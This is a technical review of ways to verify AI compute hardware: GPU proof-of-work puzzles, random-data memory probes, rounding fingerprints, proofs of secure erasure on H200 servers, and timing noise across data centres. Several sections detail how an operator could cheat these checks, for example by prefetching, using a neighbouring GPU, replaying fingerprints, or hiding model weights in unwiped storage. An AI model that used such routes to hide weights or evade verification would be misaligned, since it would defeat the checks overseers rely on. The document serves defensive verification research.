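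On the T4, 1,000 puzzles took an average of 18.8 seconds each. At the stated difficulty of 2^13 attempts, that is only about 440 hashes per second. One core of a modern processor can compute a hash of this size in about a millisecond, so it might solve the puzzle faster than the GPU did. The list of parameters gives a different difficulty, one success in 2^24 attempts, but this can't be right for these runs because the GPU would have had to write nearly a terabyte per second to memory, about three times what a T4 can manage. Like a timed checksum, a puzzle is a reliable measure only if the verifier knows the fastest way to solve it.

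**Sequential puzzles.** A verifiable delay function is a calculation that nobody can speed up by splitting it among processors, but whose result is quick to check. The version here repeatedly squares a number and keeps the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. If the starting number is 4 and the divisor is 77, the results are 16, 25, 9 and 4. Each step needs the previous result, so extra processors don't help. However, anyone who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can work out that four squarings lead back to 4 and answer at once. Real puzzles use a divisor too large to factor, and whoever creates it must keep the factors secret from the prover.

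Monfared and colleagues ran 256 of these chains in parallel on the T4, each with about a million squarings. Response times vary much less than for hash puzzles, so the verifier needs fewer responses. But an ordinary processor core is probably faster than a GPU at a single chain of squarings. A server with 256 cores could run one chain on each, so a correct, on-time answer is weak evidence that a GPU did the work.

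**Matrix puzzles.** The prover generates two large matrices from a seed, multiplies them and hashes the product, then repeats this with new matrices until the hash falls below the target. The work runs on tensor cores, the units that do most of the arithmetic in AI models. The H100 tests used 32,768 × 32,768 matrices.

To check that *A* times *B* equals *C*, the verifier picks a random column *r* of zeros and ones and compares *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*. This takes far less arithmetic than repeating the multiplication, and a wrong product passes each round at most half the time. Monfared and colleagues use five rounds, so a wrong product has at most a 1 in 32 chance of passing. The verifier also needs the product, which at this size takes up 4 GB in single precision.

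Rounding causes a more serious problem. Tensor cores round their results, so the two sides rarely match exactly, and Monfared and colleagues suggest accepting small differences. But a prover could then do one multiplication and repeatedly change the last digit of an entry in the product and rehash it until the hash meets the target. At a difficulty of 10, an honest prover needs about a thousand multiplications, while a cheating prover needs only one. Exact arithmetic, which they mention as the usual remedy, would largely prevent this if the verifier also used more rounds.

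All three puzzles slow down when a language model shares the GPU. The squaring puzzle is most sensitive to work on the general arithmetic units, and the matrix puzzle is most sensitive to work on the tensor cores. Running puzzles continuously stops the operator from pausing a hidden program during a check, but it uses power and memory and slows legitimate work.

### Why one solving time reveals so little

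The clearest results for a shared GPU come from the hash puzzle on the T4, with 300 puzzles in each condition.

| Also running on the GPU | Mean solving time | Speed compared with idle | Chance that one puzzle takes over 30 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.0 s | 100% | 21% |
| TinyLlama, 1.1 billion parameters | 33.3 s | 57% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 51.6 s | 37% | 56% |

The averages differ clearly, but individual times overlap a great deal. Each attempt at a hash puzzle is like a lottery ticket with the same small chance of winning, so a GPU that has searched for 30 seconds is no closer to the answer than when it started. Solving times with this property follow an exponential distribution. If the mean is *m*, the chance that a puzzle takes longer than *t* is

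exp(−*t*/*m*).

The standard deviation of this distribution equals its mean. For SAGE's checksum, by contrast, the standard deviation was only 0.2% of the mean.

A verifier therefore has to average many solving times. The standard error of the average over *n* puzzles is *m*/√*n*, so quadrupling the number of puzzles only halves it. To tell an idle T4 from one running the larger model, the verifier needs 12 puzzles to keep false alarms and misses to 5% each. For the smaller model it needs 35, which take about 11 minutes on an idle GPU.

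Monfared and colleagues recommend at least 20 puzzles. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, a 20-puzzle test would still miss the smaller model about 18% of the time. They calculate a suitable limit in an appendix, but their main algorithm sets the limit at the expected average. A GPU running at exactly the required speed would fail that test nearly half the time.

Easier puzzles would give a faster answer, because accuracy depends on the number of puzzles and not on how long each one takes. If they were 32 times easier, an idle T4 could solve 35 in about 21 seconds. This works until network delays become a large part of each response time.

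A verifier also can't use the table to work out a model's size from the delay. A large model that is loaded but idle does almost no arithmetic, while a small one serving many users may do a lot.

### Random data in the GPU's memory

The fourth probe tests whether data is still in HBM, and it is the closest of the four to a memory checksum.

1. The verifier places a large block of random data in HBM. The prover returns a hash to confirm that it arrived.
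2. After a random wait, the verifier sends fresh random values and starts its clock.
3. The GPU runs many copies of Argon2id, which mix the stored data into their calculations, and combines the results into one short hash.
4. The verifier stops the clock, compares the answer with one it computed in advance, and checks the time.

The data is random so that the operator can't compress it to make room for another program. If the operator moves it to the server's ordinary memory, the GPU has to fetch it over PCIe, the bus that connects it to the host. For *S* bytes and a link that carries *B* bytes per second, the delay is roughly

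*S*/*B*.

On the H100, the block was 60 GB. Over 550 tests, the gap between response times with the data in HBM and with the data in host memory was more than 350 milliseconds. The added instruction in SAGE's experiment caused a delay of 3.6 milliseconds, about a hundredth of that gap. Network noise that would hide SAGE's delay therefore matters little here. The messages travelled over Google Cloud's ordinary virtual network, and the two groups of times also stayed distinct in a separate test with remote execution.

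Monfared and colleagues don't set a time limit or report error rates for this probe. Even if all 550 responses had fallen on the correct side of a limit, the true error rate could still be about 0.5%.

The measured gap is also smaller than the formula implies. An H100's PCIe link carries at most 64 GB per second in each direction, so fetching 60 GB should take at least 0.94 seconds. Reading the same data from HBM takes about 0.02 seconds. If the gap was close to 350 milliseconds, the GPU fetched little more than a third of the data. That would be acceptable if the verifier's random values determined which part the GPU fetched, but an operator who could predict that part could use the rest of the memory.

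### What a pass shows, and how to cheat

A pass is evidence that random data occupies 60 GB of the GPU's memory. An H100 normally has 80 GB, so about 20 GB is left for everything else. When Monfared and colleagues ran a 72-billion-parameter model alongside the test, the GPU's memory couldn't hold both, so part of the random data moved to host memory and the response was visibly late.

The same limit applies to honest users. The probe barely affected speed or power use in a ten-minute test, but an inference server would have to give up three quarters of its memory. The probe therefore suits GPUs that should be idle, or are allowed to run only small models, better than busy servers. Filling all the memory at once would leave a hidden program even less room, but the GPU couldn't do other work while its memory was full.

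The formula assumes that the missing data must cross the link after the challenge arrives and that the GPU has nothing useful to do while it waits. An operator might get around these assumptions in several ways.

**Fetching ahead.** One stage of the design reads the block from beginning to end, so if the operator moves only the last 10 GB to host memory, the server can start fetching it when the challenge arrives. The transfer takes about 0.16 seconds and adds no delay if the GPU needs longer than that to process the first 50 GB. Reading the whole block in an unpredictable order would prevent this. Monfared and colleagues say their accesses are random, but Argon2id's own random reads cover only its 1 MiB of working memory.

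**Hashing on the host.** The operator might avoid moving the displaced data by having the host's processor run the copies of Argon2id that use it and send only their short results to the GPU. Argon2id runs well on ordinary processors, so the time limit would have to account for this.

**Using a neighbouring GPU.** Many servers connect their GPUs by NVLink, which on an H100 carries 450 GB per second in each direction. Fetching 60 GB from a neighbour takes about 0.13 seconds, a seventh of the time it takes over PCIe. The neighbour could also compute the answer, with almost no delay. Monfared and colleagues mention NVLink but tested only host memory. They explicitly accept outsourcing to an identical GPU.

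This is less damaging than it was for SAGE, because the neighbour has to give up 60 GB of its own memory. If the verifier gives every GPU different data and challenges them all at once, the operator can move the data around but can't increase the total free memory without an undeclared GPU.

The operator can also keep a copy of the random data in host memory, overwrite the original after one challenge, and restore it before the next, which takes about a second. The verifier chooses each wait uniformly at random between 0 and 120 seconds, so an operator who uses the memory for the first 10 seconds after a challenge has only an 8% chance of being caught each time.

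Monfared and colleagues see no practical advantage in other distributions, but an exponential distribution with the same average wait of 60 seconds would raise the chance of catching a single misuse to 15%. It would sometimes leave long gaps between challenges, but the operator couldn't tell when one had begun. Even with the original schedule, an operator who repeated the misuse after each of 50 successive challenges would have about a 99% chance of failing at least one check.

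### A fingerprint of the GPU model

Monfared and colleagues use differences in rounding to stop the operator from answering with a different kind of GPU. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which numbers are added can change the sum. With three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total then rounds to 101. GPUs add thousands of numbers in parallel, and the order depends partly on the design of the chip.

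*Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (Wimbauer, Möller and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that multiplies 0.02 by 0.005 10,000 times and adds up the products. The exact sum is 1, but an A100 gives about 0.99999994 and an H100 about 0.99999905.

In Monfared and colleagues' design, the GPU runs a fixed series of calculations in several shapes, which trigger different kernels. It hashes the rounding errors into a short identifier, which it uses to scramble the random data before the memory test. A GPU with different rounding errors would produce the wrong identifier and so the wrong answer.

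The identifier can't distinguish one chip from another of the same model, because their arithmetic circuits are identical. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) confirmed this with A100s rented from two cloud companies. One card used PCIe and the other a different connector, but their outputs matched bit for bit.

Some different GPU models match too. In *Hardware and Software Platform Inference*, Zhang, Foerster and colleagues (2024) could tell GPU types apart with 83.9% to 100% accuracy with full access to the AI model, but they couldn't separate an RTX 8000 from an RTX 2080 Ti, which belong to the same generation. Cankaya traces part of the difference between GPU types to the generation of their tensor cores, so an H100 and an H200, which share a generation, may also be hard to separate. If the two match, an operator who declared an H100 but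 installed an H200, which has 141 GB of memory, could hold the memory test's 60 GB of random data and still have about 80 GB free.

The fingerprint also depends on software. Wimbauer and colleagues tested 30 combinations of GPU, serving program and attention code (the code that relates the words of a text to one another). When the models always chose the most likely next word, the researchers identified all three components every time from the models' written answers alone, with as few as 113 prompts. When that choice was partly random, they identified the GPU type correctly 58% to 78% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

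In Cankaya's tests, moving from CUDA 11.8 to 12.1 changed a model's internal values on an A100 by 1–5%, so a verifier must fix the software versions before comparing fingerprints. Moving from 12.8 to 12.9 changed nothing, and minor firmware differences didn't affect the outputs. A program that secretly copied users' prompts also wouldn't change the fingerprint, as long as it left the model's arithmetic alone.

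The fingerprint is also easy to forge in its present form. Its input is fixed, so every GPU of the same model with the same software produces the same identifier. An operator could rent the right GPU once, store the identifier and reuse it on other hardware, just as altered software can store the hash of an approved program. Monfared and colleagues acknowledge that the scrambling step is not a secure binding to the hardware.

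A fresh random input for each challenge would stop this replay, but Cankaya has also reproduced the rounding in software. His emulator runs on an ordinary processor and imitates an A100, H100, L40 or L40S. In a test of one attention block on a 4,000-token text, it matched all 71 million intermediate values exactly. The emulation is slow, so a verifier could include the calculation in the timed part of the test and reject late answers. Nobody has yet measured how large the time margin would be.

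## Wiping all memory on H200 servers and proving it

A verifier can get rid of altered software without finding it first. The device overwrites all its memory with data that the verifier controls, proves that the data is there, and only then loads the approved software. A protocol that confirms such a wipe is called a proof of secure erasure. Monfared and colleagues' memory test works in a similar way but leaves part of the memory free for other programs.

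### Filling a sensor with random bits

In 2010, Perito and Tsudik, in *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure*, proposed this for small devices such as sensors. Perito was one of the researchers who had shown a year earlier that leading software checks were open to attack. He and Tsudik chose an easier goal. They would not try to detect malicious code, only make sure that none was left. Their basic protocol has four steps:

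1. The verifier sends as many random bits as the device has writable memory, and the device stores them.
2. The device sends all the bits back.
3. The verifier sends the new software, which the device writes over the random bits.
4. The device confirms that it has the software.

A verifier can fill a device's memory with random bits and then ask for them back. Nobody can compress random bits, so a device that returns all of them had no room to store anything else. This proof doesn't depend on timing, but it assumes that the verifier knows how much memory the device has, that nobody helps the device, and that the code for sending and receiving is in read-only memory.

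Returning every bit is slow, so Perito and Tsudik replaced the second step with a short checksum. An ordinary hash would not work, because the device could hash the bits as they arrived and throw them away. Their checksum therefore uses a key, which is the last part of the random data. The device can't start the calculation until the key arrives, so it has to store all the data before it.

On a sensor with 644 KB of memory, sending the data took about 59 seconds and the fastest checksum took another 28 seconds. To save time, they suggested checking only a random tenth of the memory. If malicious code fills 1% of the blocks, they put the chance of catching it at 99.94%, but their formula gives 99.4%, so the code would escape detection about ten times as often as they thought.

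They also found a way to combine the first and third steps. The verifier encrypts the new software and sends the result instead of random bits, since encrypted data looks random to anyone without the key. Once the device has passed, the verifier reveals the key and the device decrypts the software in place.

### A seed instead of a stream

Later researchers wanted to avoid sending so much data. If the verifier sends a short random seed, the device can use it to compute the data that fills its memory. But the device could also discard that data and recompute it when asked, so recomputing has to be slow, and the verifier again has to time the device's answers.

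*Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025) traces early attempts to prove that memory has been erased. Dziembowski, Kazana and Wichs published the first protocol in 2011, but its computing time grows with the square of the memory size. This is practical for a few kilobytes, but for a GPU with over 4 billion 32-byte blocks of memory, it would take one processor core on the order of ten thousand years. Karvelas and Kiayias found a much faster method in 2014, but could prove only that it erases 1/32 of the memory. *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (Trujillo-Rasua, 2019) then used round-trip times to rule out a distant helper, but did not calculate how likely a cheater was to pass.

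Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024), in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*, addressed all three problems. Their method uses a graph, a set of nodes joined by one-way arrows that never form a loop. Each node has a label, which is the hash of the node's number and the labels of its parents, the nodes with arrows leading into it:

*L*(*n*) = *H*(*n*, *L*(*p*₁), …, *L*(*p*_*k*))

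The seed determines the hash function *H*, so each wipe produces different labels.

The simplest graph, a chain in which each node has one parent, gives almost no protection. A cheater could keep only every thousandth label, freeing 99.9% of the memory, and rebuild any missing label with at most 999 hashes. This takes a fast processor core about 24 microseconds.

Bursuc and colleagues therefore designed a graph with many more arrows. Suppose the device should store *m* labels, but a cheater keeps only *s*, chosen from anywhere in the graph. At least *m* − *s* of the required labels then each lie at the end of a path of γ or more nodes that avoids everything the cheater kept. Rebuilding any one of those labels takes at least γ hashes, computed one after another. Graph theorists call this property depth-robustness.

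Most of the labels are only scaffolding. The device computes them, uses them to make other labels and then overwrites them. The graph's layout lets it do this in place, with very little memory beyond the space that the final labels will fill. The whole exchange works like this:

1. The verifier sends the seed.
2. The device computes the labels and fills its memory with the final ones.
3. The verifier asks for the label at a random location and starts its clock.
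4. The device looks up the label and returns it. The verifier rejects a wrong or late answer, and otherwise asks for another.

A cheater who keeps *s* of the *m* labels answers each query in time with probability of about *s*/*m*, and *r* queries in a row with probability

(*s*/*m*)^*r*.

The verifier needs 112 queries for a 99.9% chance of catching a cheater who hides 6 KB in a 100 KB device. For the same chance of catching 1 GiB hidden in 130 GiB, roughly the main memory of an H200, it needs about 900 queries, which take less than a second at a millisecond each. Catching a 1 MiB malicious program would take about 920,000 queries, or 15 minutes. The test is therefore much better at finding hidden model weights than small malware.

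Gil-Pons and colleagues timed seven erasure protocols on three microcontrollers, erasing 2 to 8 KB over Bluetooth. No protocol was best in every case. On the fastest device, the lightest graph method filled the memory in 0.6 seconds but took 7.2 seconds in total, mostly because of its 71 queries. Each query took over 90 milliseconds, long enough for a helper on the internet to answer in place of the device. The experiment measured how long the protocols took and didn't test whether they keep helpers out.

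### How many hashes fit into a millisecond

Amodo Design, an engineering company, tried the graph method on a server with H200 GPUs in 2026. The company's account of the work, by samdorey, in *Memory Wipes*, states the security condition as

*q* < γ,

where *q* is the number of hashes a cheater can compute before the time limit. The server's processor computed 40.9 million hashes per second. With a limit of 1 millisecond,

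*q* = 40,900,000 × 0.001 = 40,900.

The graph's design requires γ to be a power of two, so Amodo chose the next one up, 65,536. The millisecond is an assumption, which Amodo considers generous because reading memory takes about 100 nanoseconds and fast data-centre switches add microseconds.

The number of stored labels in one of these graphs equals γ, which is why a single graph for the whole memory is so slow to compute. For 130 GiB and 32-byte labels, that graph has about 4.4 billion final labels and takes 9.1 trillion hashes, or about 61 hours at the measured speed. It is also far stronger than necessary, because a cheater would need almost two minutes to rebuild a label and the time limit is a thousandth of a second.

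Amodo therefore divides the memory into chunks of 65,536 labels, or 2 MiB, and gives each chunk its own graph. Bursuc and colleagues proved that this is safe, because rebuilding any label that a cheater drops still takes at least γ hashes within its chunk.

We can estimate how much work this saves from the formula for the graph's size. A graph with 2^*k* final labels takes about 2(*k*² + *k* + 3) hashes per label.

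| Labels per graph (γ) | Hashes per stored label | Time for 128 GiB at 40.9 million hashes per second |
|---|---|---|
| 2^32, one graph | 2,118 | 61.8 hours |
| 2^20 | 846 | 24.7 hours |
| 2^17 | 618 | 18.0 hours |
| 2^16, Amodo's choice | 550 | 16.0 hours |

Smaller graphs therefore cut the work to about a quarter. The rest of the gain comes from computing many chunks at once. The 40.9 million figure appears to be for a single core, in which case 32 cores would need about half an hour. Chunks also reduce the verifier's work, because it has to compute only the graphs it will query. For 900 queries, that is slightly more than 1% of the prover's work.

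A prover with 32 cores can't rebuild a missing label any faster than a prover with one, because each hash on the path needs the result of the one before. The margin therefore depends on the fastest single core that a cheater could use. It is currently a factor of 1.6, so a core that is 1.6 times faster, or a time limit of 1.6 milliseconds, would break the condition. The margin is easy to widen, since according to the formula, doubling γ adds only 12% to the work, and a margin of 25 adds 54%. The timed checksums on PCs and GPUs couldn't be given a wider margin, because their designers had to detect delays of about 1% or less.

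The choice of hash function is a possible weakness. Amodo uses BLAKE3, a standard hash function, on the GPU and a faster function built from the AES cipher on the processor. samdorey says the function doesn't have to be cryptographically strong as long as nobody can predict its outputs without computing them, but even that is a demanding requirement. Functions like the AES one look random to people who don't know the key, but the prover must know the key to compute the labels. With the key, it can also run AES backwards and might recover part of a label from a later one. The security proof assumes that labels can be computed only in the forward direction, so someone should check whether the AES function satisfies this before relying on it.

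### What Amodo measured and what it estimated

Amodo began with a Raspberry Pi 5, a small single-board computer. An operating system normally hides the physical memory from programs and moves their data around, so the engineers built the wiping program into the kernel of a stripped-down Linux. They had to work out exactly which memory the system needed, because overwriting the wrong part crashed it. A simple, single-threaded first version slowly filled over 1,900 MB of the 2 GB of memory and all of an attached solid-state drive (SSD). The engineers then worked on making it faster.

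The results for larger machines include both measurements and estimates. The table lists a GB200 compute tray, a newer NVIDIA server unit, but Amodo did not wipe one.

| Result | Basis |
|---|---|
| Over 1,900 MB of 2 GB wiped on a Raspberry Pi | Measured |
| 1 TB written to one SSD in about 1 hour 35 minutes | Measured |
| GB200 tray without disks: 43 minutes | Scaled up from tests on the H200 server |
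| GB200 tray with 15 TB of disks: over 24 hours | Scaled up from the one SSD |
| Less than 1 GiB left unwiped | Expected from a minimal Linux image |

A rough calculation supports the 43-minute figure. A GB200 tray has 144 processor cores and up to 960 GB of processor memory. If each core matched the measured speed, filling that memory would take about 47 minutes. But those cores are a different type from the ones measured, and nobody has shown that they are as fast.

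The 24-hour estimate is probably too pessimistic because it assumes that 15 TB goes to disk at the average speed of Amodo's single SSD. That drive was advertised at 4,000 MB per second but slowed to between 70 and 180 MiB per second after writing about 12 GiB. A tray that wrote to eight such drives at once would need about three hours, and better drives would shorten that further.

Amodo has corrected its figures once. The original post left out part of the requirement to store only labels that are slow to rebuild, which made its wipe times wrong. The mistake is easy to make and important, because a server computes hundreds of scaffolding labels for each label it is allowed to keep. The corrected account still doesn't include timings for the query phase or describe any attempt to cheat.

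### Sending the data may be faster after all

For memory other than disks, sending random data may be better than using the graph. Amodo rejected that option because filling a rack's roughly 500 TB would take two to three hours over a 400-gigabit link. But a GB200 tray has only about 1.7 TB of HBM and processor memory, which the same link could fill in 35 seconds, compared with 43 minutes of hashing.

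A prover also can't recompute random data without the seed, so the condition on γ disappears. The verifier can generate the data from its own secret seed, so it doesn't need to store the data. The verifier would have to produce 50 GB per second, and someone would need to test whether a server can store data at that rate.

The mathematical guarantee is tighter too. Bursuc and colleagues also analysed a protocol that sends random data and then asks for random blocks. For the graph method, they get a tight result only for attackers who never guess a label. For all other attackers, the proof counts only

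256 − log₂ *m* − log₂ *q* ≈ 209

of the 256 bits in each label. With 130 GiB of memory, it gives no guarantee against someone who hides less than about 18% of it, or 24 GiB. For random data, the corresponding gap is about 0.4%, or half a gibibyte. Nobody is known to have exploited the larger gap, and longer labels would shrink it, but it is big enough for a substantial language model.

### Everything has to be full at the same time

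A wipe proves little if the prover can move data elsewhere during the wipe. samdorey gives the example of wiping two disks one after the other, which lets an attacker copy data from the second to the first between the two wipes. All connected memory therefore has to be full before the first query.

The 43-minute figure is valid only if someone has removed or disconnected the disks. An SSD can typically return a small block in about a tenth of a millisecond, so if a tray's disks are connected but not wiped, a cheater can keep the missing labels there and still answer within the 1-millisecond limit.

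Other servers pose a similar problem, because they could help a cheater answer queries. Bursuc and colleagues allow the cheater a helper with unlimited memory, but assume that it is too far away to answer in time. As with SAGE, a machine in another rack would be close enough to help. The long time limit is a conservative assumption about how much the cheater can recompute, but it also gives helpers more time to answer. A limit short enough to exclude a neighbouring machine would be hard to enforce, so the operator would have to wipe all machines that can reach one another quickly, or disconnect them first.

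**Solid-state drives.** A drive usually contains more flash memory than it advertises, often around 7% more, and its firmware controls where each block is stored. Filling 15 TB of advertised space could therefore leave about 1 TB that the verifier can't query. SNIA, a storage industry association, warns in *Is the Data Really Gone?* (2022) that physical copies of data can survive an erasure, and advises against simple overwriting for flash. Drives have a "sanitize" command for erasing all physical locations, but the verifier has to trust the drive's firmware to carry it out.

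**Switches.** Network switches also have memory, and Amodo lists them as an open problem. NVIDIA's manual for its InfiniBand switches, which connect servers in many AI clusters, describes a command that erases the switch's internal SSD, after which the operator must reinstall the switch's software. The command is useful for removing ordinary leftover data, but it relies on the software it is supposed to remove and gives an outside verifier no proof of erasure.

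**Drivers and firmware.** The server can't overwrite the wiping program or the GPU driver it needs. Amodo expects these to occupy less than 1 GiB. 1 GiB could hold a model of about 2 billion parameters at four bits each, which is small by current standards, but it is more than enough for malware. The verifier can't tell which program filled the memory, since a modified one can compute the same labels. Firmware that only the vendor can replace also survives the wipe.

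The verifier also has to know how much memory the server has, because an operator could fill all the declared memory and keep a model in an undeclared module. Someone on site can look for such modules and disconnect the cables, but could also cut the power for a few minutes, which clears HBM and ordinary processor memory without any hashing. For a supervised server, the proof is therefore most valuable for storage that keeps its contents without power, although it is also slowest and least complete there.

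### Loading the approved stack

On Perito and Tsudik's sensor, read-only code receives the new software, so nothing that survives the wipe can tamper with it. A server doesn't have this protection. The program and driver that survive the wipe also help load the approved stack, so if an intruder has altered them, they can alter the stack as it arrives.

A timed checksum of the surviving software could help here. Attacks on such checksums often need spare memory for a clean copy of the approved code, and a server has very little right after it fills its memory with random data. The verifier could check the software then, before releasing any space. Perito and Tsudik suggested a similar check on a smaller scale, in which the final checksum also covers the device's working memory. Nobody has yet combined a full wipe and a timed checksum on a GPU server, and the checksum would still depend on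 firmware that it can't inspect.

Their encryption trick could also work here if the verifier sends the data itself instead of a seed. The encrypted copy of the approved software and weights would fill part of the memory during the test, and the server would decrypt it in place afterwards. This would avoid a second transfer, but the verifier or someone it trusts would have to hold a copy of the operator's weights.

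Once the server is running, the wipe no longer protects it. An intruder can enter through a bug in the approved software, and the operator can load something else over the network. Repeating a 43-minute wipe every day would take up 3% of the server's time, plus the time to reload the model. A 24-hour wipe is practical only rarely. Amodo plans to investigate partial wipes, but these would have to stop a prover from moving its data into whichever part is not due to be wiped. The company intends wipes to work alongside devices that record network traffic and repeat a sample of the declared computations. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* gives wipes the same supporting role in checking compliance with a treaty.

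## Timing noise in data-centre accelerators

A timed checksum on a GPU has to detect delays of about 1% or less, so the response time of an unaltered GPU must vary by less than that. The A100 used in SAGE met this condition. Studies of whole data centres, however, have found much larger differences between GPUs of the same model, mostly because each GPU adjusts its own clock speed.

### Why the clock speed changes

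The verifier needs the GPU's clock speed to evaluate a response time, and on a modern GPU that speed can change many times a second.

Firmware on the GPU raises the clock speed and voltage until the chip reaches its top speed or its power limit, and lowers them when the chip draws too much power or gets too hot. *PACER* (Jain, Morris and colleagues, 2026) studied the MI300X, an AMD data-centre GPU with a 750-watt limit. Its firmware adjusts the clock every one or two milliseconds, but many of the kernels in a language model finish sooner than that. A light kernel lets the clock rise, the next heavy kernel then draws too much power (occasionally 1.7 times the limit), and the firmware cuts the clock. The same kernel can therefore run at different speeds depending on what ran before it.

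A checksum is easier to manage because it repeats the same work for half a second or more, so the GPU's clock speed has time to settle. Starting conditions can still differ, since a GPU that has just finished a heavy job is hotter than an idle one. The verifier can reduce this effect by warming up the GPU for a few seconds before the challenge.

Heat causes slower changes in GPU speed. For *PRISM* (2025), Golden, Kuchnik and colleagues ran the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on GPUs in Meta's data centres and recorded the causes of speed changes reported by the GPUs. Thermal limits accounted for 76% of the changes. *Hardware-Attributed Operator Profiling for PyTorch* (2026) reports that a GPU's clock speed typically differs by 5–15% between measurements taken minutes or hours apart.

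Chips of the same model also differ, because small variations in manufacturing change how much current each one leaks and how fast it can run (*ClusterBench*, 2026). *Not All GPUs Are Created Equal* (Sinha, Guliani and colleagues, 2022) compares two V100s running the same calculation. Both drew about 300 watts, their limit, and both were at about 44 °C, but one ran at 1,327 MHz and the other at 1,440 MHz. The slower one took about 8% longer.

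### Memory, scheduling and the link to the verifier

HBM stores each bit as a small electric charge that leaks away, so the memory controller has to refresh it. Refreshes briefly block part of the memory every few microseconds. A half-second checksum spans more than 100,000 refreshes, so the pauses average out. However, hot memory often needs more frequent refreshing, which can slow an entire run. Refreshing affects SAGE less than it would affect a test of all the GPU's memory, because the region SAGE reads fits in the A100's 40 MB cache.

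Data-centre GPUs also detect and correct memory errors. Correcting a single flipped bit takes almost no time, but on cards with GDDR memory, a cheaper alternative to HBM, turning correction off can increase speed by freeing some memory bandwidth. The verifier therefore has to know whether correction is on, since an attacker could use the extra speed.

Scheduling on the host adds timing noise even if the GPU runs steadily. *What Irregularity Costs* (2026), a comparison of GPU programming languages, found that the measured time of a single kernel launch includes the delay before the host detects that the kernel has finished. The driver checks briefly for completion and then sleeps, and waking it takes about 130 microseconds. In one test this delay made the slowest runs appear four times slower, although the kernel's own run time was steady.

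Ivanov and colleagues treat the communication time between processor and GPU as a constant that they can measure once. That is reasonable for SAGE's half-second run, where 130 microseconds is 0.03% of the total. It would not work for a run of 100 microseconds, short enough to exclude a helper device, because waking the driver could take longer than the checksum. *Autotuning GPU Thread Block Sizes for Large-Scale Stencil Applications* (2026) describes the same problem for short kernels in general, since the fixed overhead of launching and timing them makes up more of the measurement.

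Other users' programs can slow the checksum by taking processing time or memory bandwidth. The verifier can require exclusive use of the GPU, but neighbouring GPUs still heat the air and may share its link to the host. Velička, Vysocky and Riha (2025), in *Methodology for GPU Frequency Switching Latency Measurement*, tested only the front row of GPUs in an eight-GPU server to avoid the effect of heat on the row behind.

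A network adds more variation, although it added little to Checkmate's timings in an office. Golden and colleagues found that the slowest data exchanges between servers took up to ten times as long as the average. Those exchanges involved many GPUs at once, so a single challenge and reply should vary less. The result is still a reason to put the verifier inside the server.

### Differences across fleets

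Sinha and colleagues' study is the natural baseline, although its GPUs are now old. They ran a large matrix multiplication on more than 90% of the GPUs in each of five large computing centres. Speeds varied between GPUs of the same model by 7–9% at four of the centres and by 5% at the fifth. These figures exclude outliers, some of which took 1.5 times as long as the median GPU. Water cooling reduced the variation in temperature but not in speed.

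Golden and colleagues tested more than 20,000 NVIDIA GPUs, from the V100 to the H200. For each kind of GPU and calculation, they compared the median times of 2,944 to 6,808 GPUs, then repeated the calculation on a typical one. Wawdhane, Kumar and Das (2026), in *GEM*, ran a test closer to everyday use. They ran a 7-billion-parameter language model on 128 L40s, a data-centre GPU with GDDR memory, and compared how much text each produced per second.

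| Study and hardware | Difference between GPUs | Variation within one GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Sinha and colleagues, V100s in the Summit supercomputer | 8% | 0.12% |
| Sinha and colleagues, V100s in the Longhorn cluster | 9% | 0.44% |
| Sinha and colleagues, AMD MI60s in the Corona cluster | 7% | 6.06% |
| Golden and colleagues, V100 to H200 | 1.64–14.04% | 0.98–6.46% |
| Wawdhane and colleagues, L40 | 27.7% | Not reported |

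The studies define variation differently, so the rows are only roughly comparable. Wawdhane and colleagues, for example, compare the fastest GPU with the slowest. Still, on Summit the difference between GPUs was more than 60 times the typical variation within a single GPU.

The figures for timing variation within one GPU are less consistent, partly because the calculations differ in length. Each calculation on Summit took about 2.5 seconds, long enough for the clock speed to settle, whereas Jain and colleagues found considerable variation in kernels lasting a millisecond or less. Corona's GPUs were also running close to the temperature at which they automatically slow down.

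Timing variation also depends heavily on the kind of work. In Sinha and colleagues' tests, the run times of two programs limited mainly by memory varied by only about 1% between GPUs. These programs drew less power than matrix multiplication, so nearly every GPU could run at its top clock speed. A good checksum might therefore fill every instruction slot while drawing as little power as possible. SAGE's integer arithmetic may help by leaving the power-hungry tensor cores idle, but its published results don't include power use. Even with clocks at their maximum, however, run times varied by 14% for an image-recognition model trained on single GPUs.

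### What repetition removes

For a checksum, the response time on a particular GPU can be written as

*T* = μ + *d* + *h* + *e*,

where μ is the average for the model, *d* is the GPU's permanent difference from that average, *h* is slow drift from heat and similar causes, and *e* is the noise that changes from one run to the next. If the verifier averages *n* runs taken close together, the standard deviation around μ is

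√(σ_*d*² + σ_*h*² + σ_*e*²/*n*).

Averaging repeated runs shrinks only the last term. In SAGE's experiment, σ_*e* was 0.9 milliseconds, so averaging 100 runs would reduce its contribution to 0.09 milliseconds. But if another A100 is 1% slower, it will take 4.9 milliseconds longer on every run, and averaging can't remove that difference.

One time limit for all A100s would therefore reject some clean GPUs and accept some running altered code. SAGE's limit is 496.4 milliseconds. A clean GPU 1% slower than the one tested would average 499.0 milliseconds and fail nearly every time. A GPU 1% faster than the one tested, running SAGE's added instruction, would average 492.7 milliseconds and nearly always pass.

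### Calibrating each device

The verifier can remove *d* by measuring each GPU separately and setting a limit for each one. This works only if the differences between GPUs persist, and they largely seem to. Summit's GPUs varied by about the same amount on every day of the week over eight weeks, and slow GPUs in the Longhorn cluster tended to stay slow. Over a week, Wawdhane and colleagues measured a lasting difference of up to 7.7% within one eight-GPU server.

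The verifier has to trust that the software was clean during calibration and that the clock, memory and power settings were the approved ones. It also has to know that nobody slowed the GPU on purpose. An operator who makes a GPU 1% slower during calibration gains about 5 milliseconds in every later half-second check, more than the 3.6 milliseconds that SAGE's extra instruction added. Comparing the GPU with others of its model would be unlikely to expose this, since a 1% difference is normal.

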